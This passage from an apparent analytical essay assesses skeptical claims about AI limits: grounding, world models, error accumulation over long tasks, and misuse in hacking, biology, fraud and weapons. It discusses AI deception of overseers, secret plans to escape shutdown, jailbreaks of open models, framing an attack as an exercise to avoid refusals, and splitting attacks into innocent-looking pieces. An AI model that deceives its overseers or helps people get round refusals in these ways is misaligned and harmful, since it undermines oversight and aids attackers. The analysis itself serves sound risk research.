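To apply the behavioural form, we have to ask how good a guide text is in each kind of work. For money and code it is very good. Bender and Koller list bank accounts and file systems among the abstract worlds that people can talk about. A bank balance is a record, and a command is text whose effects a manual describes. So even if the behavioural form is true, we should expect it to give little protection against AI-assisted hacking or fraud. We should expect trouble where the record doesn't match the facts. The thief's email was well written, and its wording didn't show who had sent it. A folder called "old copy"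 may hold the only copy. A clerk who worked entirely from a screen could make both mistakes, and the remedy for the first is the same for clerk and agent, which is for somebody to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun's objection to language models concerns their behaviour. He uses "world model" to mean a part of a system that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system took a given action. A system with a world model can try out plans internally before it acts. LeCun thinks that people acquire most of their world model by watching and handling things, much of it before they can speak, and that hardly anyone writes this knowledge down because everyone has it.

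He often supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one second of a quiet kitchen is almost identical to the next, while text condenses what many people noticed over centuries. Children blind from birth still learn how objects behave, from touch, sound and conversation.

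Text also contains more spatial information than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which language models encoded the coordinates of cities better than chance, and larger models did better. After seeing a few examples of directions on a grid made of text characters, GPT-3 could handle rotated grids. These results count against the idea that text-trained models have no map of the world, but they concern layout, while LeCun's examples tend to involve weight, friction and things falling over.

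Robots now under development make the argument harder to settle. In a recent summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, the robot's joint positions and recordings of its movements, so some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. The developers started with models that had already learned from text and images, which is a difficulty for the view that language models are a dead end. LeCun could reply that the models learn from the recordings of movement what they could not learn from text.

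LeCun's own approach has produced results too. Predicting video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf, so he has a network predict a compressed description of the scene. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while he still worked there, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from its training data. The same year, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to it. Robots at the end of 2026 can do at least this much, and may be able to do a good deal more.

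LeCun's strongest evidence is that models' abilities are uneven. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, yet in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), where Kelly and colleagues at Google gave models questions that people find easy, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Researchers still dispute whether language models have world models at all, and van Duijn and colleagues present evidence on both sides. The world models LeCun proposes as an alternative would also need checking, because they are trained to predict, as was the network described earlier that predicted planets' orbits without learning the law of gravitation.

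Even if LeCun is entirely right, he has identified a limit of the present method, and he is working to remove it.

### What could still go wrong

The behavioural limit makes some catastrophes less likely while it lasts. An AI system that can't handle physical objects needs people to run its power stations and replace its broken chips, so people keep a way of stopping it. This weakens the fourth premise of the loss-of-control argument, that people can't stop such a system, but doesn't refute it, because a system with access to money can pay people to do this work, and they may not know who they are working for.

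Fluent falsehood remains. Floridi and colleagues offer a neat test for it. Take the set of claims that a reader would draw from the model's answer, and the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The answer is sound if the first set lies entirely within the second:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the reader's situation, including what they want to know. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it gave a customer a false account of the refund policy for bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay. A chatbot at the payments company Klarna failed it by answering a programming question, correctly, when its documents covered only customer service. The test therefore measures whether sources support a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true.

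Floridi and colleagues conclude that such failures are built into the architecture. Their definition doesn't establish that, since a careless human clerk could fail in the same way. The Air Canada case doesn't support the behavioural form either, because the correct policy was available in full as text, and software could have compared the answer with it before the customer saw it. Questions whose answers nobody has written down are harder, such as whether a bridge bearing has rusted since the last inspection, because there is no document to check against. Someone has to inspect the bearing, and the model has to be able to decline to answer until they do.

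Models' advice on physical tasks goes wrong for a related reason. Writers leave out what they take for granted, such as the firm, level ground needed to jack up a car. A driver stuck on wet grass may not mention the grass because he doesn't know it matters, but a mechanic standing beside him would see it at once. Developers could reduce this risk by training models to ask about the surroundings and by testing advice with people who are carrying it out. A written exam would probably miss the problem because whoever sets the question has already decided which facts matter.

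Readers also supply meaning that isn't there. The castaway took "Cool idea, great job!" as praise from someone who had thought about her catapult. When a colleague writes "I checked the figures", we have some reason to believe they did, but a model may produce the same sentence because reports often end that way. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that legal systems have rules of evidence and standards for expert testimony because words fail to match the facts in predictable ways. A court can ask a witness what she saw, and a useful counterpart for an AI agent is a log, kept by separate software, of which files it opened and which calculations it ran.

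### Deception without understanding

In the ordinary sense, to deceive someone is to intend them to believe something false. If the semantic form is true, models intend nothing, so they can't deceive anyone in this sense.

Safety work needs a sense of "deception" that doesn't require understanding. Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that male wasps try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchid understands nothing, but the resemblance spread because it fooled wasps. Similarly, we can say a model deceives when its output leads an overseer to a false belief and it produces such outputs because training rewarded that effect. Unlike mistakes from ignorance, which fall in all directions, deceptive outputs cluster where they are rewarded and where the overseer can't check. More knowledge tends to reduce mistakes from ignorance, but it may only make deceptive outputs more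 convincing.

Bender and Koller call it a deception when their octopus poses as the missing castaway, even though they argue that the octopus doesn't know what any of the words mean. None of the grounding arguments rules out real models behaving like this, and experiments would have to show how often they do.

The behavioural form isn't very reassuring here either. An ungrounded system might be bad at lying about the weight of a box, but people oversee AI agents mostly by reading what the agents write, and a system can learn very well from text what will satisfy a reader. Looking inside the model may help, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that if models' internal states do have content, it may not match human concepts. A researcher who searches for a state that corresponds to lying might find one that tracks only whether an answer is likely to please. So an overseer also needs evidence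 that the agent didn't write. For example, when the agent reports that it has paid a supplier, the company can check with the bank and the supplier.

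## What follows if models cannot reliably combine steps?

Compositional generalization means solving new problems by combining known parts or steps in new ways. Some skeptics hold that neural networks can't form combinations absent from their training. Others hold that networks can, but that they can't carry out a long series of steps without making mistakes. The debate began with the first claim, and the evidence has since shifted it towards the second.

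### From sentences to puzzles

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They explained this by supposing that thought is built from reusable parts. The neural networks of the day gave no reason to expect the two abilities to go together, since a network could learn one sentence without the other. If the abilities did go together in a network, they added, that network would only be running a symbol system.

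Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018. They trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. A network trained on "jump" only by itself, and on many combinations of other verbs, got about 1% of the new "jump" combinations right. In 2023 they trained a transformer on a series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. It got more than 99% of the "jump" test right, but still failed when the output had to be longer than any in its training data.

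*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. It broke each problem into a graph of small calculations to show which step went wrong. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, after training on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. The models did best where their training data contained the same chunks of calculation, which suggested that they were matching stored pieces. In one unfamiliar type of multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

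Those models have since been replaced, and a current model can write a short program that multiplies numbers of any length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim again on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The Apple team used four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules, and analysed 25 samples per model at each size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the whole stack to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. Near the size at which they failed, they also began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. When the models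 were given the algorithm, they still failed at about the same size.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found that the Apple experiment wrongly scored models zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat. Lawsen, who credits Claude with most of the writing, also quoted a model that stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves "to avoid making this too long". Several models succeeded when asked to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures.

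This reply explains only some of the failures. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it. Lawsen estimates that the models had room to write out the Tower of Hanoi moves for 12 or 13 disks, yet most collapsed before nine. Writing a program for the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise, so doing it shows only that a model knows the method, which people little doubted.

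Raju and Netrapalli (2026) got closer to the cause in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They ran about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that memorized solutions would not help, and gave the model a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. The model no longer had to work out the solution, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

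One possible explanation for these failures is small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word counts towards the next one. These errors may build up over a long text until one is large enough to make the model write a wrong symbol. A curve with two adjustable numbers fitted nearly all the results. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, but the idea also suggested a remedy that worked. When the prompt had Gemini Flash tag each digit with its place in the number, making the digits easier to tell apart, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

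These experiments suggest that the models of 2025 mostly had the right method for combining steps but made errors carrying it out. *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), however, still describes failures to combine known parts as systemic in agents built on language models. The systems of December 2026 can presumably get further through the same puzzles, so if the skeptics' claim is true, errors must still accumulate, but over longer tasks.

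### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. For a model that is right 99% of the time,

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

so it completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time. Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning in a 2023 talk to argue that models that write one word after another are doomed.

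*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest task a model can complete with probability s has about ln s / ln p steps, where p is its accuracy per step. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. An improvement that would look trivial on a single-step test therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, which makes it harder to use pⁿ to prove a lasting limit. But finishing 200 steps 99% of the time would still require an error rate of no more than about one in 20,000 steps.

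Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's assumption that mistakes are independent. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total as new words arrived. Models that answered without written reasoning became less accurate as the task went on. Their accuracy fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record, so one mistake made the next more likely. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. In a related test, GPT-5 could take 2,176 words at once and give the right total at least 80% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. But numbers can be added in any order, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 could follow 2,176 steps that each depended on the last.

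The assumption that one mistake ruins everything matters more. Dziri and colleagues included a term for recovery in their own proof. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step while the work is on track, and c the probability, at each step after a mistake, of getting back on track. The probability of being on track after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

which settles at c/(c + ε). If c is zero, this is pⁿ again. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was tiny, because a model that multiplies the wrong numbers will reach the right product only by luck. But an agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug has a much larger c. With ε at 1% and c at 20%, the agent is on track 95% of the time, whether the task has 200 steps or 2,000.

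Recovery is possible only when someone can undo the mistake. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, c is zero no matter how capable the agent is.

### Do failure rates change during a task?

Researchers measure the length of real tasks by how long a person needs, because these tasks don't come divided into equal steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from the research organisation METR, estimated the length of task that each agent completes half the time (its 50% horizon). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The study also found that newer agents adapted better to mistakes, which older ones had repeated, but still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information.

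Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant failure rate over the course of a task would explain METR's data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. A constant rate predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, and METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. At a constant rate, an agent with an even chance of finishing a 70-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about an hour. The good fit suggested that agents rarely recovered from mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which is well above what a constant rate would predict.

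In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. That makes very long tasks more achievable than he had thought and very short ones less safe. He also warned that two curves fit the data about equally well but give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ twentyfold.

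The failure rate may only seem to fall as tasks get longer, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even when the rate within each task is constant. For example, an agent might have a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one. If half the tasks are hard, it completes 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 63% squared, or 39%, of the twenty-minute tasks. It does better than that because most of its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

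*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish these cases, and looks at repeated runs instead. When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so agreement between runs helps to separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. None of the main analyses showed that rate falling. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it seemed to rise, though only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rise could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than the human times suggest.

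For now, then, we don't know whether mistakes accumulate faster or slower than pⁿ implies, and nobody should rely on a calculated 99% horizon.

### Adding a checker

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call to the model supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for a single new move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. If a call is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right move with probability

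1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99 and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote selects a wrong answer about once in a million steps. The 200-step task that succeeded 13% of the time would then succeed more than 99.9% of the time, using roughly three times the compute.

This result disproves the claim that a system built from language models can't execute a long chain of steps. It doesn't show that such a system can plan one, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps so small that the right answer was also the most likely one. Voting also removes only mistakes that vary from one call to the next. If a model misreads a clause in a contract the same way every time, the misreading wins the vote. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, but one step of the full puzzle still needed 18 rounds of voting.

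Working one step at a time also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) includes a version in which the model receives only the current position, so that errors in the record of earlier moves can't mislead it. But without that record, the model can't detect those errors either.

A checker can also be a separate program. Once someone has written a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. Outside mathematics, the checker may lack the rules it needs. Shahid and Rothe pair a language model with a theorem prover that tests each proposed goal against rules the agent has learned. In their example, an agent in a game wants a coin that lies beside a fire. The prover has no rule about fire yet, so it approves a plan to walk up to the fire, and the agent loses 50 health points. The agent then adds a rule that leads the prover to reject such plans, and because this is a game,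 the mistake does little harm.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that critics have mistaken a missing layer of checking, memory and control for a defect in language models. A skeptic could accept this and still be right that a model without that layer cannot reliably combine steps. But that limitation would be a poor reason to feel safe, because any developer can add such a layer without waiting for a new kind of AI.

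### One success in twenty

Take the 200-step task again, with no checker along the way. A hospital that needs the task to succeed for every patient can't use a system that manages it 13% of the time. Someone who needs only one success can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.134)²⁰ ≈ 0.94

Real tries are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which 83% of the sets ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. In the extreme case, an agent would always succeed at 13% of tasks and never at the rest, and 20 tries at one task would be no better than one. So 94% is the best case for a person with a single fixed goal. A person who would accept any one of 20 different targets has better odds, because whatever makes the agent fail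 on one target may be absent from the next.

The person also has to recognize success. With no way to distinguish good runs from bad ones, picking one of the 20 at random gives 13% again. Suppose a check accepts every good run and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. The probability that an accepted run is good is

0.134 / (0.134 + 0.866f)

If the check accepts 5% of bad runs, about three quarters of the runs it accepts are good. If it accepts half of the bad runs, fewer than a quarter of the runs it accepts are good. Checking is close to ideal for code that either opens a lock or doesn't, but a business plan may take years to judge.

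Failures also have to be minor enough to allow more attempts. A program that crashes on a private computer costs a few cents, but after a failed attempt to bribe a guard, there may be no chance to try again.

### Which dangers remain

If models cannot reliably combine steps, that removes most of the danger from long plans that a system must carry out unaided and without feedback. When each step has a 99% chance of success, a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. This weakens the second premise of the loss-of-control argument, that AI systems pursue goals over long periods. The effect is greatest for secret plans, because a system that is hiding its aims can't ask anyone whether the last step worked, and one visible failure may lead people to shut it down. Short plans can still succeed. At the same rate, a ten-step plan works 90% of the time, and a person who checks the work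 every ten steps can turn a long plan into a series of short ones.

Ordinary long tasks become more worrying. With 99% reliability per step, a supervisor who watches the first 20 steps of a 200-step task will see nothing wrong 82% of the time, although the whole task will probably fail. About a quarter of the failed runs get past step 100 before their first mistake. By then, an agent moving customer records to a new database may have changed thousands of them, and a half-finished move can be worse than none. Developers can limit the damage by saving the state of the work at intervals and requiring a person's approval before any irreversible step. Research that gets agents to notice and report their own mistakes would also help by raising c.

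Where software can check each result, as in much of programming and mathematics and in breaking into computers, the claim that models cannot reliably combine steps gives little reason to expect weak performance. Developers testing for dangerous abilities should therefore measure success over repeated attempts. If a tester gives an agent one try at each break-in task, a 13% success rate shows only how often a single attempt works. To learn what a patient attacker could do, the tester would have to run the same task 20 times, then try 20 different targets, and report how often at least one attempt succeeded.

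## What harm can people do with systems that never become general?

A person who misuses an AI system can make up for most of what it lacks by choosing the goal, understanding the situation and carrying out the steps the system can't. In 2022, as an experiment, the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals set a molecule-designing program to look for poisons instead of medicines. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The program couldn't hold a conversation or plan an attack. Nobody made the molecules, which would have taken a chemist, ingredients and a laboratory. The limits that skeptics predict for AI would protect us from misuse only if people couldn't easily make up for them.

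### Breaking into computers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes gave the attackers login details that didn't work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country.

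Criminals don't need the best models for this. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair is public for some days before users receive it. GLM-5.3 used such repairs to identify flaws in the current version, then built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. The team had spent over $100,000 to get that far, and a similar sum on Google's Chrome without success, so a criminal's first attack would cost far more than $1,000.

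If the skeptics are right that models cannot reliably combine steps, that limitation would prevent more harm than any other they propose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. If each step had a 95% chance of success and mistakes could not be repaired, an unattended agent would finish all 32 steps 19% of the time. But a skilled person can take over wherever the agent stalls, much as people did at the decision points in the 2025 campaign. The limitation would therefore prevent most unattended attacks on large networks but only a few supervised ones.

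### Biology and chemistry

Language models can do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In a 2025 test of practical virology, experts averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks resembling the work of making a virus. Some could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

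This is good evidence for the grounding objection, because much of what the novices lacked seems not to have been in any text. If the objection also holds for future models, it removes much of the danger from untrained people, but much less of the danger from trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and may need only advice. Models have also improved in the year since the trial, and today's may well help novices more.

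Specialized design tools raise a different problem, because they learn from measured sequences and structures instead of prose. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that a model trained on genomes had designed complete viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked when built. The model's developers had left out of its training data viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. If such tools can only interpolate, their designs will be relatives of known organisms. That would rule out the most exotic threats, but some known organisms can already cause a pandemic.

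### Fraud and impersonation

In a late 2024 study, Fred Heiding and colleagues had an AI system research 101 volunteers and write each of them a personal email. The emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic message. In mid-2025 somebody imitated the voice of the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. *Black October* (Scribner 2026) reported that by October 2026 banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts without authorization.

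None of the three skeptical claims, if true, would reduce fraud by much. Fraudsters reuse old stories, work through messages and payments, and need only a few steps. If one message in a thousand succeeds, 100,000 messages yield 100 victims. If a limit on AI's abilities halved the success rate, there would be 50 victims, but the fraudster could get back to 100 by sending twice as many messages, at almost no cost.

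### Autonomous weapons

A drone that steers itself into a vehicle needs to recognize the vehicle on video and keep it centered in the picture. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides have fitted drones with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10% to 20% of drones hit their target without such software and 70% to 80% with it, though these figures come from the war rather than a trial.

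The grounding objection hardly applies, since the weapon's software learned from pictures of the things it hits. Errors also have little time to accumulate in a flight of a few seconds. If the interpolation claim is correct, a recognizer trained on tanks in open fields may miss a tank under camouflage netting, which makes the weapon less useful, and may also mistake a tractor for a gun carrier, which makes it more dangerous to civilians. Tests in unfamiliar terrain and weather would be worth running whichever of the three claims is correct.

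### Why a model can't tell who is asking

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that this can never be the main defence against misuse. In their phishing example, an attacker wants to get into a large company through one of its employees. The attacker has a model scan social media, pick out people who reveal a lot about themselves and write each of them a persuasive message. The attacker then uses the passwords victims hand over. Recruiters and salespeople ask for much the same help. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the tasks, and the plan for combining them exists only in the attacker's own software.

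A model that has only the request to go on can't distinguish phishing from marketing, so it would have to block half of the marketing emails to block half of the phishing emails. A developer could give the model more information about its users, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would expose private data to anyone who broke into the system. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model's refusals deter casual offenders.

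Their argument is strongest for fraud and weaker for biology, where few people outside specialist laboratories have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, can also monitor activity across many requests, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by noticing suspicious activity across accounts, which it then banned.

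Refusals may be less useful when models are weaker. To have a model carry out a whole attack from one instruction, an attacker would have to describe the attack in that instruction. If the model can manage only ten steps at a time, the attacker has to divide the work into pieces, and each piece looks more innocent than the whole. So if models can't reliably combine steps, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defences gets stronger.

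### The balance between attack and defence

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are unusual enough to justify stopping companies from selling some models. In a 2026 reply, which the Knight First Amendment Institute also published, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance). Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool because defenders have better access to their own systems.

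The precedent is incomplete because fuzzers only find crashes, while models can now also do some of the expert work of turning a crash into an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected defenders, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect a rough transition, and they describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended.

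Slow repair is the most serious practical objection to relying on downstream defences. The period in which attackers can use a published flaw is roughly

days until the user installs the fix − days until attackers have a working exploit

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a clinic installs fixes after 30 days. When attackers needed five weeks to build an exploit, the clinic was safe. Ament and colleagues needed less than two days for each Firefox version, which would leave the clinic exposed for 28. A model that finds flaws sooner doesn't help this clinic and may harm it, because every published fix tells attackers where to look. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was shrinking this interval, as Uren (2026) reported.

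The events known to security staff as "Black October" tested how quickly defenders could repair software. OpenAI's technology helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. People had missed the flaws for more than a decade. The fixes came out on October 21, 2026, and dozens of sites briefly went offline to install them. Two days later, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* that attackers were using the flaws. Scribner wrote that many organisations had so far avoided massive harm. Defenders had found the flaws first, but this advantage lasted only a day or two and helped only those who acted within that time.

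Another objection is that some attacks need to succeed only once. A mail filter that stops 97% of phishing is valuable because each message that gets through does limited damage, but a defence that stops 97% of attempts to cause an engineered pandemic may not be good enough. However, retrying is riskier for someone buying the materials for a biological weapon than for a hacker, because every rejected order can lead to a police investigation.

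Companies that make DNA to order screen each request by comparing it with known dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI design tools to turn 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, working only on computers, and found that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. At that rate, someone who placed five independent orders would have a 14% chance of getting at least one through. They would probably be caught if the flagged orders led to investigations, and they would still have to turn the DNA into a weapon. Suppliers that don't screen are a larger gap. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest also tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

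### How well safeguards inside models work

Some developers' models refuse harmful requests far more often than others. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, so the comparison needs an outside check. The Decoder reported a similar finding by government testers in Britain and America, who found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped develop exploits without refusing. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

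So good refusals are possible, at least against crude attempts. In a less crude attempt, Ament and colleagues described their attack on Firefox as a security exercise and met no refusal from any company hosting GLM-5.3. And once people can download a model, they can retrain it to remove its refusals, whatever the developer did.

Filtering the training data should be harder to undo, because prompting can't draw out knowledge a model never acquired. Moonshot tried it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had seen the model's hacking ability rise with further training, although it wasn't aiming for that. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept general programming tasks. It then tested the model on attacking recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each.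 A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that hardly hinders an attacker who only needs to break into one of several targets. If there are three targets like those in the test, and the results are independent, the chance of breaking into at least one falls from 99.9% to 99.3%.

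Whether that was worth doing depends on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do. Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Kimi would have beaten it by 4.8 points without the cuts but scored lower with them, so by this measure the release gave attackers nothing they couldn't already download. This restraint will have little effect if other developers keep improving their models' hacking skills. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

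Moonshot's result is also relevant to the interpolation claim. Removing the hacking patterns lowered the model's score by only about a tenth, but if models only recombine stored patterns, the drop should have been much larger. Some hacking material may have slipped past the filter. More likely, ordinary code contains most of the pieces, since a programmer who understands how to fix a memory error already understands much of how to exploit it.

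Biology seems easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of small models. The models' general abilities didn't decline, and their knowledge of the filtered topics stayed low even through 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of text that had been removed. They could still use such information when someone included it in a prompt, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look up.

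### How long the head start lasts

Closed models usually gain an ability some months before open-weight ones, and defenders can use the time to prepare. AISI put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures come from different tests and models, so they don't show a clear trend, but by all of them defenders have less than a year.

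Anthropic used the head start to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered so much. He had argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing trends without causing a collapse, since GLM-5.3 later reached the same level and little seemed to change. After Black October he still largely held this view, though he admitted he was nervous. His evidence doesn't quite support it, because defenders had already had Mythos for about four months when GLM-5.3 arrived in August, and we can't infer from the calm that followed what would have happened without those months.

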